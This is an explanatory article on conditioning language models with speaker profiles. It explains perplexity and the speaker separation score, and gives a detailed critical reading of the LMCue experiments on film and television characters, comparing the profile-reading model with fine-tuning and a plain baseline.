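# Speaker profiles as input to language models: effects on dialogue and behaviour

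## How a speaker profile is given to a language model, and how its effect is measured

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It can also write text by picking words from these predictions one at a time. Without further information, its predictions lean towards whatever was most common in its training text. A speaker profile is a set of facts about a person or character, such as age, profession, country or a short description, that researchers or developers give the model so that what it writes or predicts fits that person. Each item in the profile is called a profile field. In many papers, "persona" means the profile or the role it describes, and "persona conditioning" means making the model's output depend on the persona. Studies of film and television often also give the model production metadata, such as genre, year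 and plot, which describes the work rather than the speaker.

A speaker profile can be expected to have an effect because the same words can mean different things when different people say them. *Reference-less Analysis of Context Specificity in Translation with Personalised Language Models* (Vincent, Dowek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "They're done!", which means something different from a baker with a batch of cookies than from a frenzied king with treacherous subjects.

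### Whose profile it is

Suppose the profile describes a 58-year-old nurse from Ireland. A scriptwriter might want the model to write the nurse's lines. If the nurse is a chatbot's user, the profile is meant to make the answers suit a nurse, perhaps by using clinical terms without explaining them. A researcher might want the model to predict the nurse's answer to a survey question, which requires no dialogue.

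Papers on all of these use the same vocabulary, so it is easy to misapply a result from one to another. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and calls the scriptwriter's case role-playing and the chatbot's case personalisation. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) argues that the usual measures of consistency in dialogue do not transfer to the survey case. There, the model has to pick a point on a rating scale from a partial demographic profile, with no conversation to go on. Convincing dialogue for an Irish nurse is weak evidence that the model can predict how Irish nurses vote.

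A line of dialogue can also depend on the listener's profile as well as the speaker's. Chen, Zheng and Du (2020), in *Listener's Social Identity Matters in Personalised Response Generation*, studied replies on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and trained classifiers to identify the genders of both the writer and the person addressed from sets of twenty replies. The best classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.68 across the four gender pairings. A study that profiles only the speaker may therefore leave out an influence on what the speaker says.

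### From a profile to a probability

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" is chosen, the model adds it to the fragment and computes new probabilities, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77.

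Each step outputs the whole set of probabilities, and a separate operation with its own rule then picks a word from it. Aboulalaâ (2026) insists on this distinction in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, and it matters later for judging generated dialogue.

Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole line. Write the line as tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and the profile as $c$. Then

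$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The bar means "given". The profile is to the right of it at every step, so it can change the probability of every token, but the probability of the profile itself is not counted. In an invented example, a model might give "ward" a probability of 0.01 after "I have to get back to the", and 0.15 when it also has the nurse's profile. If the profile contains nothing the model can use, the two products are the same. A misleading profile makes the real line less probable than it was with no profile.

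### Log-likelihood and perplexity

Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum, $\log p(y \mid c)$, is the log-likelihood of the line. It is negative for any realistic text, and closer to zero is better. Since long texts score lower simply by being long, the usual next step is to average over tokens, flip the sign and undo the logarithm. The result is perplexity:

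$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid c,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. Aboulalaâ explains that a perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. No model can reach 1 on ordinary language, because people's next words can't be fully predicted.

If a profile lowers perplexity from 20 to 19, the geometric mean probability of the actual tokens rises from 1/20 to 1/19, so each token becomes, on average, $20/19 \approx 1.05$ times as probable. A ten-token line becomes $(20/19)^{10} \approx 1.67$ times as probable, rising from about one in ten trillion to about one in six trillion. Over a hundred tokens, the factor is about 169. A 5% fall in perplexity is therefore more significant than it sounds, but it is far from transforming the text.

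The average also doesn't show which tokens became more probable. Perplexity would fall from 20 to 19 if one token in ten became 1.67 times as probable and the other nine did not change. This uneven pattern is probably common with profiles, since words like "I" and "the" have little to do with anyone's profession.

Alternatively, *Priced Guidance* (2026) treats negative log-likelihood as the amount of information needed to specify a text to a generator one token at a time. In the example, this amount drops from 4.32 to 4.25 bits per token, so the profile supplies about 0.07 bits of information per token about what the speaker will say.

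Perplexities are comparable only on the same text, split into tokens the same way. A model can score 47 on tweets and 27 on television scripts just because tweets are noisier. The useful measure of a profile's effect is the difference between the model's scores with and without the profile on identical lines.

### Ways of supplying a profile

The early method was to learn a speaker's profile from the speaker's own words. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) begins with a chatbot that contradicted itself. After training on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation, it gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and its age as 16 and then 18. Each answer was likely across all the speakers in the training data, but nothing kept the answers consistent with each other.

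To fix this, they gave each speaker a vector, a list of numbers that the network took in along with every word it produced. They did this for 74,003 Twitter users who had each taken part in at least 60 exchanges. Training adjusted the vectors along with the rest of the network to reduce prediction errors, without anyone recording a user's age or country. Users who replied in similar ways ended up with similar vectors, so if one British-sounding user had mentioned living in the UK, the network became more likely to produce that answer for another who had never been asked. Perplexity on held-out conversations fell from 47.2 to 42.2 for the Twitter users, and from 27.3 to 25.4 for 13 characters from two television comedies.

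Kottur, Wang and Carvalho (2017), in *Exploring Personalized Neural Conversational Models*, tried speaker vectors of this kind on film dialogue, but the score improved only from 42.80 to 42.74, which is within the noise of their measurements. It improved to 42.16 when they started each vector from a count of the words the speaker used instead of from random numbers.

A more basic limit is that a vector has to be learned from a speaker's lines, so an unseen speaker, one with no lines in the training data, has no vector. Kottur and colleagues merged every speaker with fewer than 50 turns into a single "unknown speaker", so their model could not tell those speakers apart. Recommender systems have the same problem with new customers, and researchers call it the cold-start problem. Li and colleagues' ultimate goal was to overcome it by generating the conversation of an arbitrary person, not known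 in advance, from that person's profile.

One partial fix is to learn a vector for each group label instead of each person, so that a newcomer needs only a label that appeared in the training data. Chen and colleagues did this for the gender pairings on Weibo. It works because gender has few values in their data, but it fails for a field with entries like "forensic accountant, formerly a nun", which are unlikely to appear in training.

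Written fields handle that case better. An encoder (a network already trained to turn sentences into vectors) converts each field into a vector, which the language model takes as input. Descriptions with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so the vector for a profession absent from the training data can still be close to those of professions that were present. Vincent and colleagues' film-character model works this way.

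The common method today is even simpler. The developer puts the profile in the prompt, the text the model is asked to continue. *Deep Persona* (2026) describes existing work on personas as relying primarily on this method. A developer writes "You are a 58-year-old nurse from Ireland", often in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before anything the user types. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers set by training. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it changes only the context and the activity inside the network. It takes almost no effort and works with any profile that someone can write down. The drawback is that the effect of "nurse" and "Ireland" on the output depends on associations the model learned from its training text, which the person writing the prompt can't see directly.

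Researchers can also add profile information during training by attaching labels to documents, so that the model learns which language goes with which label. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) tried this on newspaper text and called the evidence for better accuracy "mixed and somewhat fragile".

### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring the effect of a profile requires, at minimum, a baseline model that receives no profile but is otherwise comparable. The two models should be the same size, because adding an encoder for the profile adds weights, and a larger network usually predicts better whatever its input. Vincent and colleagues had a profile model with 159 million weights. Without the parts that process profiles, it would have had 91 million, so they built a wider baseline that also had 159 million. The smaller baseline's perplexity was up to 0.75 higher (worse) than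 the wider one's, so using only the smaller baseline would have overstated the benefit of profiles by up to that amount.

Differences in training data can mislead in the same way. In the film experiments of Kottur and colleagues, pre-training the plain model on a large collection of subtitles with no speaker labels lowered its perplexity from 42.80 to 35.22. This change was more than a hundred times as large as the one from adding randomly initialised speaker vectors. If they had pre-trained only the model with profiles, the improvement would have seemed to come from the profiles.

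With prompting, the size problem goes away, because the baseline can be the very same model with the profile deleted from the prompt.

If a model given a profile beats a plain baseline, the profile carries some information. Showing that a profile is the best way to provide that information also requires a comparison with a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the log-likelihood of new examples, such as one speaker's lines or answers that people preferred. This takes far less data than the original training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, sometimes fewer, for teaching a model to follow instructions, compared with billions or trillions of tokens for the original training.

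When a character has thousands of recorded lines, the obvious approach is to fine-tune a model on them, and a short profile is worth using only if it performs nearly as well. A profile has the advantage that one model can serve every speaker, whereas this form of fine-tuning requires maintaining a separate set of weights for each. An unseen speaker has no lines to fine-tune on, so the profile can only be compared with the plain baseline.

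### Predicting lines and writing them

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a speaker's existing lines. In this test the model predicts each word from the real words before it, but when it generates text it continues from its own words, and errors build on each other. Aboulalaâ calculates that if 3% of the probability at each step falls on implausible tokens, a 500-token text sampled from the model's unmodified distribution will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will continue from that token.

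The dialogue also depends on the rule for choosing each token. Always choosing the most probable token produces flat text that gets stuck repeating itself, an effect known as the likelihood trap. Two systems with identical perplexity can write quite different dialogue if they use different rules.

Computing the perplexity of the generated dialogue itself, with some model as the scorer, mostly rewards predictability. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a handful of generated continuations. The lowest perplexities were for one made of repetitions and one in very simple language, and the highest was for a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an odd place. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four untrained generators whose output is incoherent by construction, and these matched or beat trained models on this measure.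 *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports perplexity on both human lines and the model's own lines, because a model with low perplexity on its own lines and high perplexity on human lines is self-consistent but still far from how people write.

The remaining method is to ask people, which is slow and has its own limits. Li and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers to related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lived in, and asked whether the model with speaker vectors or the one without them was more consistent. Excluding ties, the judges chose the model with speaker vectors in 56.7% of cases. That margin is modest given that the model's perplexity was more than 10% lower. The model also still contradicted itself, as with one simulated user who lived in Jakarta, came from England, and was 18 in one answer and 16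 in the next.

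## Film and television characters: a profile-reading model against fine-tuning and a plain baseline

Film and television characters are convenient for studying speaker profiles because fans and reference sites write so much about them. A character's age and religion, for example, are often on Wikipedia, while a researcher would have to ask a real person for theirs. In *Personalised Language Modelling of Screen Characters Using Rich Metadata Annotations*, Vincent, Sumner and colleagues (2023) collected profiles from such pages and trained a language model, LMCue, to use them when predicting a character's lines. Six of the eight authors worked for ZOO Digital, a dubbing and subtitling company. Vincent and colleagues published the work in May 2024 as *Reference-less Analysis of Context Specificity in Translation with Personalised Language Models*.

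LMCue was small even for 2023, with 159 million weights, about a thousandth as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. The team trained it on a single graphics card. Its results are evidence of what a small network can learn when profiles accompany its training data. A current large model with a profile in its prompt is a different case, partly because its training text probably already covers the better-known characters.

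### The characters and their profiles

The first of the two dialogue collections, Cornell-rich, adds character profiles to the Cornell Movie Dialog Corpus, a public set of about 304,000 lines spoken by some 9,000 characters in 617 films. Two annotators at ZOO Digital wrote profiles for 863 of these characters. They started with those who speak most, covering all 714 with at least 100 lines and another 149 with 50 to 99. The 863 are fewer than a tenth of the characters but speak 44.6% of the lines.

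The second collection, Zoo, belongs to the company and is private. It contains 157,000 lines of subtitles from nine English-language television series, with profiles for 159 speakers who speak 101,000 of those lines. Other researchers can download the Cornell-rich annotations, but they can't repeat the Zoo experiments.

A speaker profile in these collections has up to eight fields:

- gender
- age bracket (child, teen, young adult, adult or elderly)
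- profession
- country of origin
- religion
- a description of a few sentences
- a characteristic quote
- additional information, in Cornell-rich only, which is mostly trivia or the actor's name

The datasets also include six fields of production metadata: genre, age rating, writers, country, year and a plot summary. This brings the total to 14 fields for Cornell-rich and 13 for Zoo. The annotators filled in the speaker fields from Wikipedia and Fandom, a site of fan-written encyclopaedias, and used the dialogue when those sources lacked the information. Religion was occasionally difficult to find, and immortal characters did not fit any age bracket.

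The production metadata came automatically from an online film database, and the sample entry that Vincent and colleagues print seems to contain a mistake. The speaker is Galvin, a Boston attorney and the hero of the 1982 American film *The Verdict*, but the metadata describes a 1974 French and Italian film about a judge. The lookup probably returned that film, *Verdict*, by mistake. Such an error does less damage if the same film supplies both training and test lines, because the network can still learn that lines with this French plot attached tend to be about lawyers in Boston. Wrong metadata can therefore work as a label for a film, which matters for interpreting most of the results below.

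### From profile fields to predictions

LMCue is a cut-down version of MTCue, the translation model that Vincent, Flynn and Scarton (2023) describe in *MTCUE*. MTCue has one encoder for the sentence to translate and another for its context. LMCue drops the first encoder, leaving a language model that predicts English lines and takes the context as extra input.

Each field is ordinary English text, and the team rewrote values that would mean little alone, so that a rating of "R" became "PG Rating: R". A small ready-made encoder, MiniLM-v2, converts each field separately into a list of 384 numbers, whether the field is a one-word profession or a long plot summary. The encoder gives "attorney" and "lawyer" similar lists before LMCue has any training on dialogue.

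The model receives each profile field as one vector, whereas a prompt today would include the text itself. *Context-Based Personalisation in Neural Machine Translation of Dialogue* (Vincent, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, gives two reasons for not putting the text directly into the model. Networks of this size handle long inputs poorly, and a long description could crowd out a one-word profession. With one vector per field, no field starts training with an advantage because it is longer. However, a whole plot has to fit into 384 numbers, which is enough for its topic but probably not for its details.

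The context encoder then expands each vector to 512 numbers and passes them all through six layers of self-attention, which recomputes each vector as a mixture of information from all of them. The resulting vector for "psychiatrist" can therefore differ between horror and comedy. MTCue gives the metadata vectors no position numbers because the order of the fields doesn't matter.

The decoder is the part that predicts the line. It has twelve layers, and at each position it holds a vector that summarises the tokens so far. To bring in the profile, each layer uses cross-attention. The position's vector produces a query $q$, and each of the $k$ encoded fields produces a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of which are vectors too. The layer then computes

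$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and a field whose key matches the query closely gets a larger share. The layer adds the mixture $m$ to the position's vector, which goes on to shape the probabilities of the next token. (Each layer does this twelve times in parallel with different learned weights.)

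Each position in the line has its own query, so the influence of each field can change from word to word. For the invented nurse, the profession might get most of the weight after "I have to get back to the", and the country might get more after "When I was growing up in".

Training has to set all the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. Cross-attention accounts for a quarter of the decoder's 121 million weights, and the context encoder has another 38 million. The plain baseline has the same total, 159 million, in a wider network with no profile input.

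### Past dialogue as a stand-in for metadata

Cornell-rich has 3.1 million tokens of training text and Zoo has 1.1 million, neither of which is enough to teach a network to do all this from scratch. Large collections of dialogue with character profiles are hard to find.

Large collections of plain subtitles are easy to find, and their lines come in sequence, so earlier lines can serve as context. Vincent and colleagues first trained LMCue on 14.7 million lines from OpenSubtitles, a public archive, and put up to three preceding lines in the slots where the profile fields would later go. About 68% of the lines had at least one predecessor. They hoped that learning to use a vector for "someone has just mentioned the ship" would prepare the network to use a vector for "adventure film set at sea". They then fine-tuned it on Cornell-rich or Zoo, with the metadata in those slots. The baseline was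 trained in the same two stages on the same text, one line at a time, without context in either stage.

To check whether the first stage was necessary, they tested models that had missed one stage or the other. The test measured perplexity on lines from unseen speakers in Cornell-rich:

| Training | Plain baseline | LMCue with speaker profile and production metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles only | 28.78 | 37.19 |
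| Cornell-rich only | 39.60 | 51.14 |
| Subtitles, then Cornell-rich | 23.62 | 22.31 |

LMCue beat the baseline only after both training stages. When trained on Cornell-rich alone, it did far worse than the baseline, so a researcher who only added a profile encoder to a small model and trained it on a small corpus would have concluded that profiles do harm. The results for models that skipped a stage come from single runs, but the gaps of 8 and 12 points are too large to be explained by an unlucky run.

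Vincent and colleagues also tried the more natural first stage, pairing the subtitles with film metadata instead of past dialogue. Final perplexity was 22.71, slightly worse than the 22.31 from past dialogue. They suspect past dialogue did better because its variety gives the network more practice with unfamiliar vectors. Film metadata repeats the same few values, whereas past dialogue is almost always new.

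### Speakers with lines in the training data

The main test used 5,000 lines from Cornell-rich and 6,000 from Zoo. The lines themselves were new to the models, but other lines by the same speakers were in the training data. Each perplexity is the average of five training runs:

| Input | Cornell-rich | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain baseline) | 23.38 | 18.41 |
| Speaker profile | 22.37 | 17.55 |
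| Production metadata | 22.04 | 17.29 |
| Both | 22.13 | 17.21 |

With both kinds of input, perplexity fell by 5.3% on Cornell-rich and 6.5% on Zoo. On Zoo, each token became about 7% more probable on average, so a ten-token line became nearly twice as probable.

However, neither model receives the preceding conversation at this stage, so the baseline has little context for each line. A few earlier lines about sails and sharks would show that the scene is at sea, and a plot summary would then add less. The gains would probably be smaller for a model that also receives the conversation so far, as every chatbot does.

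Production metadata alone gave better results than the speaker profile alone on both collections. Adding the speaker profile to the production metadata hardly changed perplexity, which rose by 0.09 on Cornell-rich and fell by 0.08 on Zoo. Vincent and colleagues treat even these differences as statistically significant, but their cut-off of 1.65 is too lenient. The standard value for a one-tailed t-test with four degrees of freedom is 2.13. The gaps between LMCue and the baseline are about ten times as large, so they are more reliable.

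So most of the measured benefit can be obtained from genre, plot and the writers' names, without any information about the character. This makes some sense for film, where characters on a spaceship, for example, will talk about the ship whatever their age or religion.

Production metadata's advantage over speaker profiles may come partly from coverage. In Cornell-rich, production metadata exists for about 96% of lines and annotators' speaker profiles for 44.6%. If the test lines have the same mix, the model with speaker profiles had little or no speaker information for more than half of them. Coverage can't explain the whole advantage, though, because production metadata also had the better average among five Zoo speakers who all have profiles.

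All these scores measure how well a model predicts existing lines. Vincent and colleagues did not use LMCue to write dialogue, and no human judges assessed whether its predictions sounded like the character.

### The speaker separation score

A fall in perplexity doesn't show whether a model has learned anything specific to one speaker. A profile that only identifies a line as coming from a crime drama would help equally with every character in the series. Vincent and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, speaker mean reciprocal rank (SMRR), which scores how well a model separates speakers.

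Take $n$ speakers, and make $n$ versions of the model, one for each speaker. With fine-tuning these are separate networks. With LMCue they are one network with $n$ different inputs. Every version then scores the lines of speaker $k$ by log-likelihood, and $r_k$ is the rank of the version that belongs to speaker $k$. If it predicts those lines better than all the others do, $r_k = 1$. Then

$$\mathrm{SMRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_k}.$$

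A score of 1.0 means the right version came first for every speaker. Ties count against the model, so two versions tied for first both get rank 2.

The five Zoo speakers provide an example. Two of them, a criminal profiler and a psychiatrist, appear to come from the same series. When LMCue receives only production metadata, their two inputs are the same, so their two versions give identical scores. Suppose these versions tie for first place on both speakers' lines, and the other three speakers each get rank 1. The score is

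$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{5} = 0.8,$$

which is what Vincent and colleagues report for production metadata alone. With speaker profiles the score is 1.0. The profiler and the psychiatrist share an age bracket, a country and a genre, so the separation has to come from other fields such as profession, description and quote. This is the clearest sign in the seen-speaker results that speaker fields contribute something that facts about the series cannot.

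1/SMRR is the harmonic mean of the ranks of the correct speaker's model, although Vincent describes it as the average rank. The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average and is sometimes far lower. For the example's ranks of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, 1/SMRR is 1/0.8, or 1.25, while the ordinary average is 1.4. The gap grows when a model does very well on some speakers and very badly on others. With ranks of 1 and 30, 1/SMRR is about 1.9 and the ordinary average is 15.5.

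The plain baseline also scores below chance. It gives every speaker the same predictions, so all five versions tie and get rank 5, for a score of 0.2. Ordering the versions randomly would score 0.46 on average, so a model should have to beat 0.46 to count as separating these speakers.

Separation and perplexity can also move in opposite directions. In the test of the two training stages, LMCue trained only on subtitles had a much worse perplexity than the baseline, 37.19 against 28.78. But its separation score among the 30 test speakers was 0.29, compared with about 0.13 for random order. It had never had a profile as input before, but the profiles still moved its poor predictions in roughly the right directions. The version with no first stage scored 0.03, the lowest score possible with 30 speakers, so its predictions almost certainly did not depend on the profile.

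### Five long-running speakers against fine-tuning

To compare profiles with fine-tuning, Vincent and colleagues picked five Zoo speakers with at least 3,000 lines each:

- a teenage student and spy in an American comedy (7,500 lines)
- an unemployed young adult on community service in a British comedy-drama (3,900)
- an actor in an American docuseries (3,200)
- the criminal profiler (3,100)
- the psychiatrist (3,100)

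For each speaker they set aside 600 lines for testing and 400 for tuning the training settings. Then they took the plain model, fine-tuned it on all of Zoo, and fine-tuned it again on the one speaker's remaining lines, which produced five separate networks. They also tried interpolation, which averages the probabilities from the speaker's network with those from the general Zoo model:

$$p(y_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{speaker}}(y_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{general}}(y_t).$$

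The general model limits overfitting when the speaker's network is trained on too few lines. Both methods follow *Evaluating Approaches to Personalizing Language Models* (King and Cook, 2020), which found interpolation to be the best approach when more of a user's text was available.

LMCue remained a single network for all five speakers, but its training data included other lines by them, each with the matching profile attached. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using past dialogue.

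| Speaker | Plain baseline | Fine-tuned | Interpolated | LMCue, speaker profile | LMCue, production metadata | LMCue, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage spy | 15.24 | 14.54 | 14.35 | 14.99 | 14.68 | 14.77 |
| Young adult, UK | 17.39 | 16.01 | 16.31 | 16.75 | 17.17 | 16.77 |
| Docuseries actor | 23.53 | 21.76 | 22.25 | 21.86 | 21.26 | 21.22 |
| Criminal profiler | 18.64 | 17.36 | 17.66 | 17.54 | 17.12 | 17.10 |
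| Psychiatrist | 21.14 | 19.50 | 19.91 | 19.89 | 19.45 | 19.47 |
| Mean | 19.19 | 17.84 | 18.10 | 18.21 | 17.94 | 17.87 |

On average, fine-tuning and LMCue with both inputs achieve nearly the same reduction from the baseline, 1.35 and 1.32 respectively, though the paper's text gives 1.32 and 1.29. Vincent and colleagues conclude that LMCue matches fine-tuning, and that it is the better choice where metadata exists because it needs only one network.

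The results for individual speakers fit that summary less well. For the teenage spy, LMCue with both inputs reduced perplexity by 3.1%, fine-tuning by 4.6% and interpolation by 5.8%. The gap between LMCue (3.6%) and fine-tuning (7.9%) was wider for the British speaker. LMCue did better than fine-tuning for the docuseries actor (9.8% against 7.5%) and the profiler (8.3% against 6.9%), and the two methods tied for the psychiatrist. A developer interested in one character could lose more than half of the possible reduction by choosing the wrong method.

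The amount of dialogue doesn't seem to explain this. The spy has by far the most lines to fine-tune on, but fine-tuning had its largest advantage with the British speaker, who has only slightly more lines than the other three. Production metadata lowered perplexity for the British speaker only from 17.39 to 17.17, so what makes these lines predictable seems to be specific to the person rather than the series. Thousands of examples of a person's speech would convey that better than a paragraph about them. This explanation is a guess, since there are only five speakers.

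The results for each input separately are a better test of the claim that profiles match fine-tuning. With the speaker profile alone, LMCue did worse than fine-tuning for all five speakers, although its score for the docuseries actor was close. It matched fine-tuning on average, and beat it for two speakers, only when it had production metadata. For the last three speakers, the score with production metadata alone was within 0.04 of the score with both inputs.

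This may be because the second round of fine-tuning used only one speaker's lines, while LMCue could learn from every character in the series. All the characters' lines carried the same production metadata, and characters in one series share topics, places and names. A network fine-tuned on the whole series and then on the speaker would have had the same advantage. Without that comparison, the wins for the actor and the profiler may reflect the value of the rest of the series more than the value of a profile.

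King and Cook found that personalising a model with users' own text worked better than adapting it to demographic groups. The results in the speaker-profile column show the same pattern, but with a smaller margin. King and Cook used only age and gender as demographic factors, which give less information than a description and a quote.

### The words that became more probable

Vincent and colleagues also looked for the tokens whose log-likelihood rose most when LMCue had both inputs, compared with the plain baseline. These are the top five for each speaker:

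| Speaker | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|
| Teenage spy | Okay, Wait, spy, Mom, mission |
| Young adult, UK | five forms of two swear words |
| Docuseries actor | Wow, ital, coffee, brain, b |
| Criminal profiler | killer, Jack, kill, close, life |
| Psychiatrist | got, killer, Will, Jack, Ab |

Some of these words follow directly from the profile fields. "Spy" and "mission" suit a spy, "Mom" suits an American teenager, and "killer" suits a crime drama. Vincent and colleagues attribute the swearing to the British speaker's age bracket.

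The swearing could equally have come from profile fields other than age. Zoo has only nine series, so a British setting and a comedy-drama genre may be enough to identify one of them. If the characters in that series swear constantly, LMCue could learn to associate swearing with any field that points to it.

The names are harder to explain by what the fields mean, since being a psychiatrist doesn't make a person likely to say "Will" or "Jack". The paper doesn't name the series, but the professions and quotes fit *Hannibal*, an American drama about the psychiatrist Hannibal Lecter. Will Graham is the profiler, Jack Crawford is his superior, and "Ab" would be the first piece of "Abigail", another character. LMCue must have learned these names from other lines in the series and connected them with the metadata. For such words, the input serves to identify a known show, and an arbitrary code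 number might have worked just as well.

Li and colleagues' speaker vectors, which contain no written facts, give a rough idea of how much identifying the speaker can help on its own. They lowered perplexity by 7% for 13 characters from two television comedies, about the same as the 6.5% reduction on Zoo. The models and scripts were different, so the match may be a coincidence. A direct test would replace each speaker's profile with a random code and retrain LMCue. If the score stayed the same, the content of the profiles would not be helping with speakers already in the training data.

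A profile can also mislead the model, as the lines that lost the most probability show. Among lines of four words or more, the largest drop was for "She was a slim and delicate pig" for the profiler and "English, Math and French" for the British speaker. Such lines don't fit the characters' demographic profiles, as Vincent and colleagues remark, but the characters do say them. The metadata improved the average by making typical lines more probable, but it made some of the surprising lines, which a scriptwriter might well care about more, less probable than they were with no metadata.

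Name tags are less useful for an unseen speaker, because no earlier lines carry that speaker's profile. Vincent and colleagues expect the names of co-stars not to help in that case, because they are unrelated to demographic fields.

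## New characters, and which profile details help most

Fine-tuning on one speaker's lines has the same cold-start problem as speaker vectors. A company subtitling the first episode of a new series has no earlier lines to train on, and neither does a chatbot when a new user signs up. Speaker profiles should be most useful in these cases, because a description of a character often exists before much of the dialogue does.

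Another approach is to ask new users about their preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and valuing worked examples. It then picks a few informative questions for a new user and infers the rest of the profile from the answers. This system did substantially better than one trained end to end by reinforcement learning, even when it used only a linear regression to model the correlations.

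Because film characters can't answer questions, Vincent and colleagues rely on existing written information about them and on what LMCue has learned from other characters about how such a person talks.

### The test with held-out speakers

Vincent and colleagues excluded from the training data every line by 30 speakers in Cornell-rich (about 5,200 lines in total) and 11 speakers in Zoo (about 6,700). The only comparison was with the plain baseline.

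| Input | Cornell-rich perplexity | Cornell-rich SMRR | Zoo perplexity | Zoo SMRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain baseline) | 23.62 | 0.03 | 17.11 | 0.09 |
| Speaker profile | 23.28 | 0.70 | 16.49 | 0.39 |
| Production metadata | 22.00 | 0.80 | 16.21 | 0.19 |
| Both | 22.31 | 0.96 | 16.35 | 0.32 |

The speaker profile alone lowered perplexity by 1.4% on Cornell-rich and 3.6% on Zoo. Production metadata alone lowered it by 6.9% and 5.3%. A ten-token line from Cornell-rich is therefore about 1.16 times as probable with the speaker profile and about twice as probable with the production metadata. Adding the speaker profile to the production metadata made predictions slightly worse on both collections.

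For speakers with lines in the training data, the speaker profile had lowered perplexity by 4.3% and 4.7%, so about two thirds of its benefit on Cornell-rich disappeared for new characters. Part of the earlier benefit probably came from profiles identifying speakers the model had seen in training, which a new character's profile can't do.

Vincent is more optimistic and concludes that the method "scales robustly" to new speakers. With both the speaker profile and production metadata as input, perplexity fell by 5.6% and 4.4% for new speakers, compared with 5.4% and 6.5% for familiar ones. But production metadata alone worked better than the two together, so these figures are poor evidence that LMCue can model a new person.

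### Why perplexity and speaker separation disagree

Speaker profiles look much better on the speaker separation score (SMRR), which measures how highly the model given the right profile ranks among models given the other speakers' profiles. On Cornell-rich they scored 0.70, compared with an average of 0.13 for random ranking.

A profile can separate speakers this well and still barely lower perplexity, because the ranking uses the log-likelihood of all of a speaker's lines together. Each held-out speaker in Cornell-rich has about 1,800 words. If the right profile makes each word only 1% more probable than a wrong profile does, all the lines together become $1.01^{1800}$, or about 60 million, times as probable, so the right profile easily ranks above the wrong one. A high SMRR therefore shows that the profile shifts predictions in the right direction, but the shift can be tiny.

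The number of productions also matters. Cornell-rich covers 595 films, and the 30 held-out speakers come from 24 of them, so knowing the film nearly identifies the speaker. Speakers from the same film get identical production metadata and tie, and ties count against the model. Each film can therefore add at most 1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, however many of the speakers appear in it. This puts the highest possible score for production metadata alone at 24/30, or 0.80, which is what LMCue scored. It must have put the right film first for practically every speaker, without any information about the person. Adding the speaker profiles broke most of the ties and raised the score to 0.96. (The paper's text gives 0.94, but both of its tables have 0.96.)

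Zoo has only nine series, so ties are much more common. If its 11 held-out speakers came from four series, for example, production metadata alone could not score above 4/11, or 0.36. The metadata scored 0.19, below the 0.27 expected from random order, even though it gave the lowest perplexity of any input. Adding it to the speaker profile lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.32, perhaps because shared metadata makes the inputs for different speakers more alike.

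Even 0.39 is a modest result for 11 speakers. Vincent and colleagues take it to mean that the right version ranked 2.56th on average, but 2.56 is again the harmonic mean. If, for example, the right version came first for three speakers and sixth for the other eight, the score would still be 0.39, but the ordinary average rank would be 4.6.

### New speakers in familiar films

Vincent and colleagues mention that the held-out speakers' productions overlap with the training data. The sizes of the data sets suggest that the overlap is almost total. The training, validation and test sets for Cornell-rich add up to about 304,200 lines, which is nearly the whole corpus. Any line not set aside for validation or testing must therefore have been in training, including most lines by the other characters in those 24 films (the corpus has about 15 characters per film). The Zoo sets also add up to the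 whole collection. For many of the held-out lines, LMCue had probably trained on the line the speaker was answering.

This would explain how LMCue recognised the films so reliably, and why production metadata worked about as well for new speakers as for familiar ones. Speaker profiles may have helped in the same way. A description that mentions the plot or the other characters will resemble the co-stars' descriptions, so it could help LMCue identify the right series even without production metadata. This would be easier on Zoo, which has only nine series, and the speaker profile did help more there.

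The test therefore supports using LMCue for a new character in a series it was trained on, such as a guest in the second season. It is weak evidence about a new character in a new film, because testing that would require holding out whole films from training.

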